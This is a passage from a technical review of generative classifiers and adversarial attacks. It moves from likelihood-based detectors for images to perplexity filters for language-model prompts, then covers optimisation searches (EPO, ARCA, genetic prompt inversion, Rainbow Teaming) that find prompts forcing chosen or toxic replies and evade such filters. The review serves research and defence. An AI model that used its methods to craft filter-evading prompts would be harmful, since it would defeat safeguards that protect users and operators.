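with constants α and η. They set η so that the median confidence on ordinary digits was 0.9. With ten classes, and negligible values for the nine wrong ones, the right class must then have e^{αℓ} = 80η. An input whose best class reaches only 8η gets a confidence of 50%, and one that reaches 0.8η gets 17%. Without η, the confidence would be close to 100% in all three cases.

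Schott and colleagues tried to make fooling inputs by starting from noise and raising the probability of a chosen digit to 0.9. This produced meaningless pictures that an ordinary convolutional network labelled confidently, but the generative classifier was not confident about such pictures. Adding η to the ordinary network made no difference, so the protection came from the likelihoods. The 2014 suggestion therefore seems to have been right for fooling inputs on handwritten digits.

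The results for perturbed digits were more mixed. The table shows accuracy after the most effective of many attacks on each digit. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network learned from digits that a gradient attack altered during training.

| Network | Unaltered digits | Total distance up to 1.5 | Each pixel changed by up to 0.3 | Up to 12 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
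| Ordinary, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| Generative | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| Generative, pixels rounded | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

The generative classifier was the most robust by total distance, and it did well with or without rounding the pixels when the attacker could change only 12 of them. When the attacker could change every pixel by 0.3, the generative classifier was right only 8% of the time without rounding. Rounding raised this to 77%, but it also raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 0% to 64%. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from nearly every MNIST pixel being close to black or white, rather than from generative modelling.

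These attackers knew the defence, and one attack used its structure by repeatedly moving the digit 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction from the most likely wrong class. But the classifier finds its scores by searching over z, which prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way, so Schott and colleagues used attacks that estimate gradients from scores or use only labels. They acknowledge that the difficulty of computing gradients may give the classifier an unfair advantage.

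The ordinary network gives some idea of how much that weakens an attack. One iterative attack left it with an accuracy of 13% using true gradients and 37% using estimated ones. The 80% in the table may therefore be too high, though the guaranteed distances mean that tiny changes won't fool the generative classifier on most digits. Many of the smallest changes that did fool it made the digit look halfway between two digits, so those mistakes are arguably reasonable.

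### Rejecting what the model finds unlikely

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, used a faster estimate that needs no search. For each label, they draw K = 10 latent vectors from the encoder and average a ratio:

p(x,y) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(x, zₖ, y) / q(zₖ|x,y)

Dividing by q corrects for the encoder picking some latent vectors more often than others. The classifiers then choose the label with the highest estimate.

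They added three detectors, each with a threshold that rejects 5% of the ordinary training data. The first rejects an input if p(x) is low. The second rejects an input if p(x,y) is low for the label the classifier picked, so a cat labelled "dog" should fail even if it is a good picture of a cat. The third ignores the input's likelihood and compares the label probabilities with those typical of the predicted class.

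Li and colleagues compared four generative designs with several discriminative ones. They used MNIST and a two-class task, telling airplanes from frogs, because two of the generative designs got less than half of CIFAR-10 right. The most robust design, GBZ, generates the picture and the label separately from the same latent vector. On airplanes and frogs, the gradient attack PGD left GBZ with 66% accuracy when it could change each colour value by up to 0.1, and left the other three generative designs with 22% to 26%. A variant with momentum lowered GBZ's accuracy to 38% and that of the other three to between 14% and 16%.

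Fooling the generative designs usually took larger changes than fooling the discriminative ones. But on digits, the momentum attack cut the accuracy of all four to below 10% when it could change each pixel by up to 0.3, so at that strength almost all the protection came from the detectors.

Many earlier defences had worked only by hiding the gradient, so Li and colleagues checked for this with attacks that don't need the classifier's gradient. One of them, SPSA, tries random changes and estimates from the scores which direction helps. They label it "evolutionary strategies", and it is the closest these tests come to an evolutionary attack on a generative classifier. It was far less effective than PGD at fooling the classifiers. On digits, the four designs kept 56% to 79% of their accuracy under SPSA and 2% to 30% under PGD.

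If the gradients had been useless, SPSA, which estimates gradients, should have outperformed the attacks that used exact ones. It didn't, so Li and colleagues concluded that hidden gradients were unlikely to explain the robustness. But this shows only that exact gradients worked better than estimated ones on the same objective, and an attack with a different objective could still have outperformed both.

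Most of these attacks were not designed to evade the detectors. In an appendix, Li and colleagues tested one that used full knowledge of the system and added a penalty, with weight λ, whenever the altered digit would fail the check on p(x,y). The first two columns below show their results for GBZ, with each pixel changed by up to 0.2. The last column, calculated from the first two, gives the share of all digits that both got the wrong label and passed the check.

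| Weight on evading the detector | Accuracy | Successful attacks detected | Wrong and undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

Li and colleagues read this as evidence that an attacker can't fool the classifier and the detector at the same time. There is a trade-off, but at λ = 1 the attack fooled both on more than a fifth of the digits. An attacker who tried several weights on each digit would do at least as well.

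On airplanes and frogs, the corresponding attack left GBZ with about 60% accuracy and another generative design with about 30%, and the detector caught only about 6% and 1%, respectively. Li and colleagues suspect that the attack found a "hole", a region of unrealistic pictures to which the model gives a high probability.

### Attacking the term that decides

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested GBZ using the original code and soon noticed that its predictions were noisy. With only ten latent vectors per label, the digit classifier mislabeled an unaltered test digit 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could submit the same digit repeatedly until the classifier got it wrong. Random perturbations with a few thousand restarts brought accuracy below 50%.

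GBZ's score for each label combines four terms: how closely the decoder reproduces the picture, how well the latent vector predicts the label, and two terms for the probability of the latent vector. Only the label-prediction term differed much between labels. So although GBZ contains a model of the picture, its choice of label depended mostly on p(y|z), a small discriminative classifier.

An attack on that term alone, averaged over 100 latent vectors to reduce noise, cut accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacker could change each MNIST pixel by up to 0.3 and each CIFAR-10 colour value by up to 8/255. The earlier attacks had used real gradients, but they were gradients of a noisy sum of four terms, three of them almost irrelevant. Much of the apparent robustness therefore came from a poor choice of objective. SPSA could not reveal this because it used the same objective.

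The CIFAR-10 version had another weakness. To reach about 90% accuracy, Li and colleagues had trained the generative classifier on features from VGG16, an ordinary discriminative network, instead of on pixels. Tramèr and colleagues altered each picture until its features matched those of a real picture from another class. This fooled the classifier and its best detector, which used label probabilities, every time. A check on the probability of the features would probably have failed too, because they looked like a real picture's features.

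On digits, the best attacks fooled the classifier and the detector with 90% probability on each try, and every time once the randomness was removed. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any of these results hold for Schott and colleagues' classifier. That classifier has no label-prediction term and compares reconstructions directly, so an attacker would at least need a different shortcut.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

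All these detectors assume that a generative model gives unfamiliar pictures a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption without an attacker by training a model on one collection of pictures and evaluating it on another.

Their main model was a flow, an invertible network f that turns a picture x into a latent vector z of the same size. Its density needs no estimate:

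log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term accounts for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues report the result in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the picture. Lower numbers mean a more likely picture.

| Training data | New pictures of the same kind | Unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
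| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to roughly 3,300 bits. The model trained on animals and vehicles therefore assigned an average house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of an average new picture of an animal or vehicle. Variational autoencoders and PixelCNN, which predicts a picture pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts tokens, also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. But a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 pictures.

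Nalisnick and colleagues explain the gap partly by the variance of the data. Images of house numbers vary less from pixel to pixel, and a model can give a high density to inputs close to the middle of its training data. With the bell curve from the blank-picture example, if the training values have variance 1 and the new ones have variance 0.25, the average log-density rises by 0.375 per value, or by about 1,150 over 3,072 values.

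A filter that also rejects suspiciously high values of p(x) would catch many of the house numbers. Li and colleagues mentioned this remedy but didn't test it. The filter would not stop an attacker who can adjust p(x) to fall in the normal range.

### Why the label hardly affects the likelihood

*Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) built classifiers from flows. A flow computes its likelihood directly, so an attacker can differentiate the likelihood without sampling noise.

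Even without an attack, a flow trained in the standard way classified 96.9% of MNIST correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10, because maximum-likelihood training hardly rewards a model for getting the label right. Knowing which of ten labels is correct saves at most log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits, while describing a CIFAR-10 picture takes around 10,000 bits, so a model that ignores the label loses only about 0.03% of its objective. Fetaya and colleagues raised the CIFAR-10 accuracy to 84% by changing the training objective or the distribution of the latent vectors, but this made the likelihoods slightly worse.

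The same imbalance weakens the check on p(x,y). To be 99.999% sure of one label out of ten, a classifier needs that label's log-likelihood to lead the others by only about 14. Log-likelihoods are in the thousands and vary between ordinary pictures by far more than 14. If an attacker gets the classifier to label a frog "airplane", p(x,"airplane") can therefore look normal. Fetaya and colleagues found that even real pictures with a wrong label did not stand out.

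Fetaya and colleagues then ran two attacks, first ignoring the likelihood filter and then trying to evade it. One was Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack. The other, the boundary attack, needs only the label the system returns. It starts from an image that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original while the label stays wrong, much like the later label-only attack on speech services. To evade the filter, they treated rejection as one more label to avoid and started from a real picture of the target class.

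These are the shares of attacks that fooled one of their classifiers and passed the filter:

| Attack | Digits, filter ignored | Digits, filter targeted | CIFAR-10, filter ignored | CIFAR-10, filter targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack | 0% | 17% | 0% | 6% |
| Boundary attack | 43% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

The filter looks very effective against the gradient attack, but useless on photographs against a boundary attack designed to take it into account. That attack's 100% success rate on photographs is more striking because the altered images had to stay within a total distance of 0.13 of the originals, compared with 1.5 for the digits.

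The 0% for digits is misleading because undetected wrong answers do exist. The boundary attack found them for 43% of the digits when it ignored the filter. The filter-aware attack did worse because it got stuck. It has to move from one real digit to another through images that the filter accepts, and Fetaya and colleagues found that a blend of two digits has a much lower likelihood than either digit. On CIFAR-10, blends of two photographs were more likely than the photographs themselves, so the filter did not block the attack along the way.

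A better density model would presumably reject such blends, but Fetaya and colleagues proved that even a nearly perfect one may not be safe. Their counterexample, illustrated here with invented numbers, has two equally common classes of inputs in 1,000 dimensions. Class A fills a ball of radius 1.01, with 1% of its members inside radius 1 and the rest in the thin shell outside it. Class B is far away, except for 0.1% of its members, which are also inside radius 1. An input inside radius 1 is therefore ten times as likely to belong to A as to B.

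Now suppose a model describes B perfectly but spreads A evenly over the ball. In 1,000 dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the model puts only 0.005% of A inside radius 1, compared with 0.1% of B. It therefore labels inputs there as B with 95% confidence. An attacker can take any member of A from the shell, move it inwards by at most 0.01, and get the wrong label. The move raises p(x) by a factor of about 22, so a filter for low likelihoods won't reject the input.

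The model's average log-probability per example is only about 0.02 below that of a perfect model, so training would barely penalise the error. Yet nearly half of all inputs are open to attack. The proof shows that a good density model isn't guaranteed to resist attack, but it doesn't show that real pictures are arranged this way.

### Modelling features, or training on attacks

One way around the house-number problem is to model something simpler than pixels. Wang (2020), in *Reject Illegal Inputs with Generative Classifier Derived from Any Discriminative Classifier*, trained a small generative classifier on the ten class scores of a finished CIFAR-10 network. Its accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.2% for the original network. With thresholds that rejected 4% of ordinary test pictures, it rejected 98% of the house numbers.

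Wang also reports that the system rejected more of the adversarial pictures as the permitted change grew. But those pictures came from standard PGD, and Wang reports no attack aimed at the rejection rule. An attacker could try to match the ten scores of a real picture from another class, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the features from VGG16. Modelling features makes ordinary unfamiliar data easier to reject, but it leaves the underlying discriminative network open to attack.

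Yin (2022), in *Generative Robust Classification*, combined a generative classifier with adversarial training. It has one network per class, whose output dₖ(x) stands for log p(x|k) up to a constant. Training raises dₖ on pictures of class k and lowers it on pictures of other classes, after an attacker has altered these to raise it as far as possible. Yin compared it with an adversarially trained softmax classifier of similar total size on CIFAR-10:

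| Classifier | Unaltered pictures | Total distance up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Softmax | 90.8% | 70.2% |

The generative classifier's advantage grew with larger changes. Hidden gradients are unlikely to explain this advantage, because the attacker had exact gradients and used an objective suited to generative classifiers, raising each wrong class's output in turn and keeping the most successful result.

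It is less clear how much we can learn about joint models from the experiment. Without the altered pictures, a network trained to separate class k from the other classes would learn the ratio of their densities, a discriminative quantity, rather than log p(x|k). Most of both classifiers' robustness comes from adversarial training, and the generative one is ahead by only two points at the standard distance.

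### Diffusion classifiers

Diffusion models gave researchers a much better generative model of photographs than the autoencoders and flows of 2018. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. To use one as a classifier, one adds random noise ε to the input at a random level t and has the network predict that noise from the noisy picture xₜ and a candidate label y. The average squared error,

E‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, y)‖²

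suitably weighted over the noise levels, gives an upper bound on −log p(x|y), up to a constant. The label with the lowest error wins. This takes many runs of a large network for every label, and with few runs the answer is noisy, which was one of GBZ's weaknesses too.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, first adjust the input to make it more likely under the model and then classify it in this way. They report about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks adapted to the defence, with each colour value changed by up to 8/255. GBZ's accuracy fell below 5% within the same limit, and the diffusion model had not trained on attacked pictures. This is the strongest result here in favour of generative classifiers. But the system combines randomness with an optimisation step, both of which have made earlier defences look stronger than they were,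 so the result needs to be tested with an independent attack like the one Tramèr and colleagues carried out on GBZ.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tested diffusion classifiers for images and autoregressive classifiers for text under distribution shift rather than attack. A discriminative classifier may rely on a shortcut, such as the grass behind most cows in its training data, and fail when a cow stands on a beach. A generative classifier has to model the cow as well as the grass. The paper reports that generative classifiers achieved the best results on five standard distribution-shift benchmarks.

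An attacker searches for a classifier's weaknesses, whereas a distribution shift changes inputs independently of them. A classifier that uses more of the picture may be harder to attack, but high accuracy on shifted inputs, such as photos of cows on beaches, doesn't show that it is.

### Recurrent and other text classifiers

For recurrent networks, the closest comparison is by Yogatama and colleagues, whose discriminative LSTMs did better than generative ones on full datasets but usually did worse with a few examples per class. They also expected the generative LSTMs to handle changes in the data better, and tested this by training on one class after another and, separately, by giving some classes no training examples. The generative models did substantially better in both settings.

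The design explains part of the advantage. If each label has its own LSTM, adding a label requires only a new LSTM and no changes to the others, while a discriminative network has to adjust weights that all the labels share. This helps when the set of labels changes but has little to do with resisting attacks that swap words.

Such swaps could still fool a generative LSTM. Its score for a label is a sum with one term per word, log p(word | earlier words, label). Suppose each of 20 words in a review favours "negative" by 0.5, for a total lead of 10. An attacker replaces three of them with words that each favour "positive" by 4. Ignoring the effect on later words, the lead falls by 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 to −3.5, and the LSTM now gives "positive" a probability of 97%. Whether synonyms that favour one label this strongly exist depends on what the LSTM has learned, just as it does for a discriminative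 network.

*Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference* (Ding et al., 2020) applies the generative approach to textual entailment with a model called GenNLI, which scores each label by the probability of the hypothesis given the premise and that label. GenNLI beat discriminative models, including BERT, when the training set was small, the labels were unbalanced, or some labels were wrong. "Robust" in the title refers to these problems with the training data, not to adversarial inputs. GenNLI doesn't model the premise, so it has no p(x) for the whole input, and a likelihood filter built on it would miss a nonsensical premise.

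*Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers* (2025) repeated the comparison with newer networks, including autoregressive and diffusion models of text. It found that the old trade-off between small and large training sets still exists but depends on the architecture. It also compared the models on noisy inputs, which are closer to an attack than a new set of labels is, but random errors rarely produce the combination of words that is worst for the classifier.

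Generative models are not always more robust than discriminative ones, even to random noise. In the 2025 paper on post-training quantization, which stores a network's weights with fewer bits, generative LSTMs were more sensitive to input noise than discriminative ones after this compression.

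## Large language models and the probability of the prompt

The joint models that people use most today are large language models. Nearly all of them are transformers, but like the recurrent language models described earlier, they assign a probability to the prompt x as well as to the reply y:

p(x,y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Calculating p(x), the probability of the prompt x, takes almost no extra computation, because a transformer computes the next-token probabilities for the prompt anyway. A chat service normally doesn't need p(x). It samples the reply y from p(y|x), which equals p(x,y)/p(x), and dividing by p(x) removes any penalty for an improbable prompt.

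Suppose a model gives a sensible prompt a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and a string of gibberish a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, and after either one it gives the same reply a probability of 0.9. The joint probability of prompt and reply is 10⁴⁰ times higher for the sensible prompt, but the user gets that reply nine times out of ten in both cases.

*Was it Slander?* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 gave the reply "Your face is ugly" a probability of about 6 in a million after the prompt "Your face is pretty." and a probability that rounded to zero after a direct request for an insult. The probability was 39% after a jumble of English words and Japanese characters that a search had found. GPT-2 would assign that jumble a tiny p(x), but this does not affect the reply.

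### Filtering prompts by perplexity

A likelihood filter brings p(x) back by rejecting prompts that the model finds too improbable. Each added token can only lower a prompt's probability, so filters use perplexity, which corrects for length. For a prompt of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If each token of a ten-token prompt has probability 0.05, the perplexity is 20. Replacing three of the tokens with tokens of probability 0.00001 raises it to 257, assuming the other tokens keep their probabilities. A filter with a threshold of 100 would reject the altered prompt. But in a 100-token prompt, the same three replacements would raise the perplexity only to 26, and the filter would accept the prompt.

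One remedy is to slide a window along the prompt and calculate the perplexity of each stretch separately. With a ten-token window, any stretch that contains all three odd tokens again has a perplexity of 257. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested perplexity over the whole prompt and over ten-token windows.

The difficult part is choosing the threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the lowest threshold that lets through every unaltered prompt in its own data, but this may still flag prompts from people who write differently. *Baseline Defenses* set its threshold the same way, at the highest perplexity in one collection of unaltered prompts. On AlpacaEval, a collection of ordinary instructions, its filter flagged about one prompt in ten, averaged over several models.

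Some legitimate text is hard to predict. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives code, web addresses and mathematics as examples, and concludes that a single threshold may not suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) adds technical documentation, jargon and text in several languages. A filter may therefore inconvenience programmers and multilingual users much more than others.

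Attacks are also rare, which makes false alarms matter more. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks. A filter that catches every attack and flags 10% of honest prompts raises about 100,000 alarms, of which one in a thousand is real. A higher threshold might cut the false alarms to 0.1% of honest prompts, or about 1,000 a day, but that is still ten times the number of attacks, and the filter would now miss some attacks. These filters also work much worse against attackers who know about them and look for text the model rates as probable.

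### Evolving a prompt that is also likely

An evolutionary search can include the probability of the prompt in its fitness. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, did this to find out what single neurons in a language model respond to. A search that only maximises a neuron's activation produces gibberish, which is hard to learn anything from. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), instead maximises

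L(t) = f(t) − λ · log perplexity(t)

where t is the prompt, f(t) is the neuron's activation, and λ sets how much fluency counts.

The table shows three prompts that EPO found for one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. The last three columns are calculated from the activation and perplexity.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 3 |
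|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" | 2.59 | 82 | 2.1 | −1.8 | −10.6 |
| "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In" | 4.71 | 549 | 4.1 | −1.6 | −14.2 |
| "OPLE COURT) st AdditionalAttoursshinelicense CopyrightSent" | 6.71 | 156,520 | 5.5 | −5.3 | −29.2 |

Each prompt wins at a different λ. The best λ varies from neuron to neuron, and nobody knows it in advance, so EPO keeps a population of eight prompts, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10. The prompts are 12 tokens long and start out random. A generation has four steps:

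1. For each prompt, compute the gradient of L, which gives a rough estimate of how much L would change if any given token replaced the one at any given position.
2. At each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the best estimates.
3. Make 32 children of each prompt. Each child has one new token, at a random position, drawn at random from the shortlist for that position.
4. Run all 256 children through the model, and for each of the eight values of λ keep the child with the highest L. One child can win several places.

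EPO has no crossover, and it needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. It often gets stuck, so every 30 generations it picks a λ at random, keeps the prompt that is best for that λ, and discards the other seven. Fluency drops for a few generations, then usually ends up better than before. A run of 300 generations tests about 77,000 prompts and takes around 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

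To judge fluency, Thompson and colleagues measured the log perplexity of 12-token pieces of real text. It averaged 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treat anything below about 6, a perplexity of roughly 400, as ordinary.

They first tried to make a chosen word the most likely next token, and banned that word from the prompt because otherwise the search often just repeats it. For "dog", EPO found "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a perplexity of 91. "Dog" is a reasonable way to continue that text, so the model was not fooled. A prompt that put "dog" much further ahead of the other words was nonsense, with a perplexity of 18,840. This fits the earlier argument about joint models that when p(x) has a large weight in the search, the result tends to be a real example of the target.

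One neuron responded to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo", and misspellings such as "exmaple". Combinations that people rarely write, such as "ie example, if", also activated it strongly. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with the 64 pieces of real text, out of 500 million tokens, that activated the neuron most. At a log perplexity of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the real text did.

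The advantage did not hold in every test. They also took 50 random directions in the model's internal vectors at each of seven layers, and looked for text that pushed the vectors as far as possible in each direction. With no limit on perplexity, EPO pushed the vectors further than a scan of 100 million tokens of real text. When they counted only prompts with a log perplexity below 6, the scan did slightly better. Much of EPO's strength in this test therefore came from text that a likelihood filter could reject.

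The results also depend on the random start, and over 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Thompson and colleagues give one reason why a search that changes one token at a time gets stuck. If an important word consists of two tokens, the search would have to replace both to improve the result, because replacing only one leaves a broken word, which lowers fluency and may not raise the activation.

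### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. For instance, only activations above 5 in the "example" neuron come mainly from examples. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, which express a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features drawn from a large set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept, which would make it a better target for a search than a neuron.

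*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) ran EPO on 205 such features from two families of language models and added two variants that can change several tokens at once. In one, GPT-4o rewrites the population every 50 generations. In the other, the search freezes the tokens that activate the feature most and some others chosen at random, and a model that fills gaps in text replaces the rest.

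Only prompts with a log perplexity between 3 and 9 counted. The lower limit excludes text that repeats one word, to which a language model assigns a very high probability. Within those limits, prompts from ordinary EPO activated the feature more strongly than GPT-4o's attempt for 97.3% of features, and more strongly than the best real text for 95.1%. The variant that fills gaps did better than ordinary EPO on 60% of features and worse on 37%.

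The upper limit is high, though. A log perplexity of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, twenty times the limit Thompson and colleagues used for ordinary text. The comparison is rough because the models and prompt lengths differ, but some of the winning prompts could still be close to gibberish.

Graham and colleagues also had EPO rewrite one sentence in each of 500 short stories to make a different word more likely later in the story. In one story, experts find a politician's healthcare plan to be either "rash" or "sound", and EPO had to make "rash" more likely. It replaced a sentence about the politician's research with "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." This satisfied the fitness function, but it made "rash" more likely in the sense of a skin condition, not a hasty plan.

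Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, viewed EPO less favourably. They compared it with the gradient search it extends, which has no fluency term, on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The plain gradient search activated the feature more strongly in 63.2% of cases. EPO performed about as well as a beam search that built prompts one token at a time without gradients.

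The two papers measured success differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Graham and colleagues found that EPO beat the plain gradient search on 92.4% of features after excluding prompts outside their perplexity limits, which removed most of the plain search's prompts. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activation. They also point out that the six prompts in their EPO runs tended to become versions of the same text, while their plain search improved six prompts independently and they took the best.

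They then tested whether fluency helps. Adding a perplexity penalty to the plain search lowered activations on 50 features chosen to be difficult. Three people, including one of the researchers, rated how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to, and the penalty made no significant difference to their ratings. Prompts with higher activations tended to be rated clearer, with a correlation of 0.65. A prompt's probability may therefore not be worth optimising for this purpose.

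Cardoso and colleagues also found that the gradient is a noisy guide to which mutations will help. When they sampled from the shortlist, tokens with the best gradient estimates were not much more likely to help than those further down, although the largest gains were concentrated near the top. Their method, ADAPT, uses the gradient for only half its mutations and takes the others from the model's own next-token predictions. It starts from several separate beam searches and keeps their descendants apart, so that one early success doesn't take over the population. It beat EPO on 78.6% of features and the plain gradient search on 70.4%.

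### Forcing an exact reply

Activating a neuron is much easier than making a model write a particular text. Skapars and colleagues studied the second problem through an unusual scenario. Someone publicly accuses a language model of insulting them but doesn't reveal the prompt, and the developer wants to find the prompt or show that none exists. They distinguish two goals:

- Exact inversion recovers the actual prompt x from the reply y.
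- Weak inversion finds any prompt x′ that makes the reply at least as likely as the real prompt did, so that p(y|x′) ≥ p(y|x).

The main search is a genetic algorithm that replaces, inserts, deletes and swaps pieces of the prompt. Its fitness is p(y|x), which requires the model's token probabilities but no gradients. An alternative search, particle swarm optimisation on sentence embeddings, did worse from a random start.

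Calculating p(y|x), the probability of reply y given prompt x, is slow for a long reply. One shortcut is to score only the first token of the reply at first and add the others as the search goes on. In a test on 30 conversations with prompts of under 15 tokens and replies of under 100, the genetic algorithm with random starts achieved weak inversion on 42% in 350 minutes with this shortcut, compared with 33% without it.

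The starting point mattered more than the search. These are the results for the genetic algorithm after 200 minutes, without the shortcut. The second row uses a network already trained to guess prompts from replies.

| Starting prompts | Weak inversion before the search | Weak inversion after it | Exact inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 13% | 31% | 0% |
| Samples from a prompt-guessing network | 72% | 83% | 0% |
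| A copy of the desired reply | 86% | 99% | 0% |

The 99% success rate reflects a low standard. If a 50-token reply has a probability of 0.5 per token after the real prompt, its total probability is about 10⁻¹⁵, and a prompt that matches this counts as a success even though the model would almost never produce that reply. The best strategy was also the least informative, because its prompt already contained the reply. Skapars and colleagues suspect that the text the search added around the reply encouraged the model to repeat it.

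Exact inversion never succeeded on GPT-2 or the larger Llama-2-Chat, even after 2,400 minutes. When the search started from the guessing network's samples, it made the prompts slightly less like the real ones.

Bayes' rule suggests why. The prompt somebody most probably used is the one with the highest p(x|y), which is proportional to p(y|x) · p(x). The search raised only p(y|x), so it did not favor text a person might type over a jumble of characters.

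A model that reads backwards would take p(x) into account. *BayesPrompt* (2026) describes how to train one from scratch on token sequences in reverse order, so that it learns to predict each token from those that follow it. Given a reply, the model generates the text before it, favouring prompts that are both plausible and effective. *PTP* (2026) trains a reversed model on text generated by the language model whose prompts it is meant to reconstruct.

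Extra information about the output also helps recover the prompt. According to Skapars and colleagues, the guessing network had moderate success when it saw the model's probabilities for every possible first token of the reply, but no success when it saw only the text. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which also tries to recover the exact prompt, advises companies to restrict access to these probabilities.

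Some replies are hard to get even when the prompt asks for them. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), GPT-4 had to put the words of a reversed sentence back in order, a task with only one correct output. It was right 97% of the time when that output was a probable sentence and 53% when it was an improbable one. As with the recurrent translators and dialogue models, the difficulty depends more on how unnatural the sentence is than on how many sentences are possible.

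### Searching for the prompt and the reply together

An auditor often doesn't need one exact reply. Any reply of a certain kind will do, such as an English answer to a French prompt. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, therefore search for the prompt x and the reply y together. Their algorithm, ARCA, maximises

φ(x,y) + λ · log p(y|x)

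where φ scores how well the pair fits the description. The second term favours replies that the model would actually give. If p(y|x) is at least 0.5, every token of y must also have a probability of at least 0.5, so greedy decoding is certain to produce it. In practice, Jones and colleagues often got the reply at much lower probabilities.

A search over prompts alone can influence the reply only by changing the prompt. ARCA can also change a word of the reply directly to fit the description, then search for a prompt that makes the new reply likely. It updates one token at a time, in the prompt or the reply, and leaves the others fixed.

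To choose a new token for the reply, ARCA scores how well each token in the vocabulary would fit. The gradient estimates how a token affects the probability of the tokens after it, but not how likely the token is to follow those before it. For the last token of the reply, the gradient of log p(y|x) is therefore zero. A single run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible token at the position being changed. ARCA adds the two parts together, ranks the vocabulary, tests the top candidates exactly, and keeps the best. It also averages the gradient over several random tokens, which worked better than taking it at the current one.

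ARCA found that GPT-2 completes "estchef tenant" with "in the city", and "Florida governor" with "Rick Scott", which Jones and colleagues count as a factual error. Across the behaviours they tested, ARCA found more examples than two earlier gradient-based optimisers did. Many of the prompts also caused similar failures in GPT-3, a larger model.

In the experiments that used ARCA to force a fixed reply, the prompt and the reply could not share any tokens. This rules out copying, the strategy that gave Skapars and colleagues their 99%. But the toxic comments used as targets were only one to three tokens long, so the results provide little evidence about whole sentences.

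The choice of φ determines whether p(x) matters. If φ is λ · log p(x), the objective becomes λ · log p(x,y), and ARCA searches for the pair with the highest joint probability under the model. In some objectives, Jones and colleagues combined perplexity terms with the description of the behaviour they wanted, so those searches looked for failures in reasonably likely text.

### Evolving an archive of questions

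A search that returns one failure gives little idea of how many others there are. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the evolved pictures, to build an archive of trivia questions that a language model gets wrong. Each cell of the archive represents a combination of topic, length and question word, such as short history questions that start with "who".

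At each step, a language model rewrites a question from the archive to suit another cell. The target model and a larger model both answer the new question, and a third model judges the answers. The new question replaces the cell's current question if it better separates the two models, with the larger model right and the target wrong. This produced harder and more varied questions than writing each one from scratch.

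The questions are fluent, so a perplexity filter would have no basis for rejecting them. Unlike perturbed and fooling inputs, they are genuine questions that get wrong answers. The weakness is that the larger model's answers are treated as correct but may be wrong.

### What a failed search leaves open

Skapars and colleagues found no exact inversions, but every reply in their test came from a real prompt, so the search had missed them all. In practice nobody knows whether a harmful prompt exists, so a failed search could mean either that there is none or that the search missed it.

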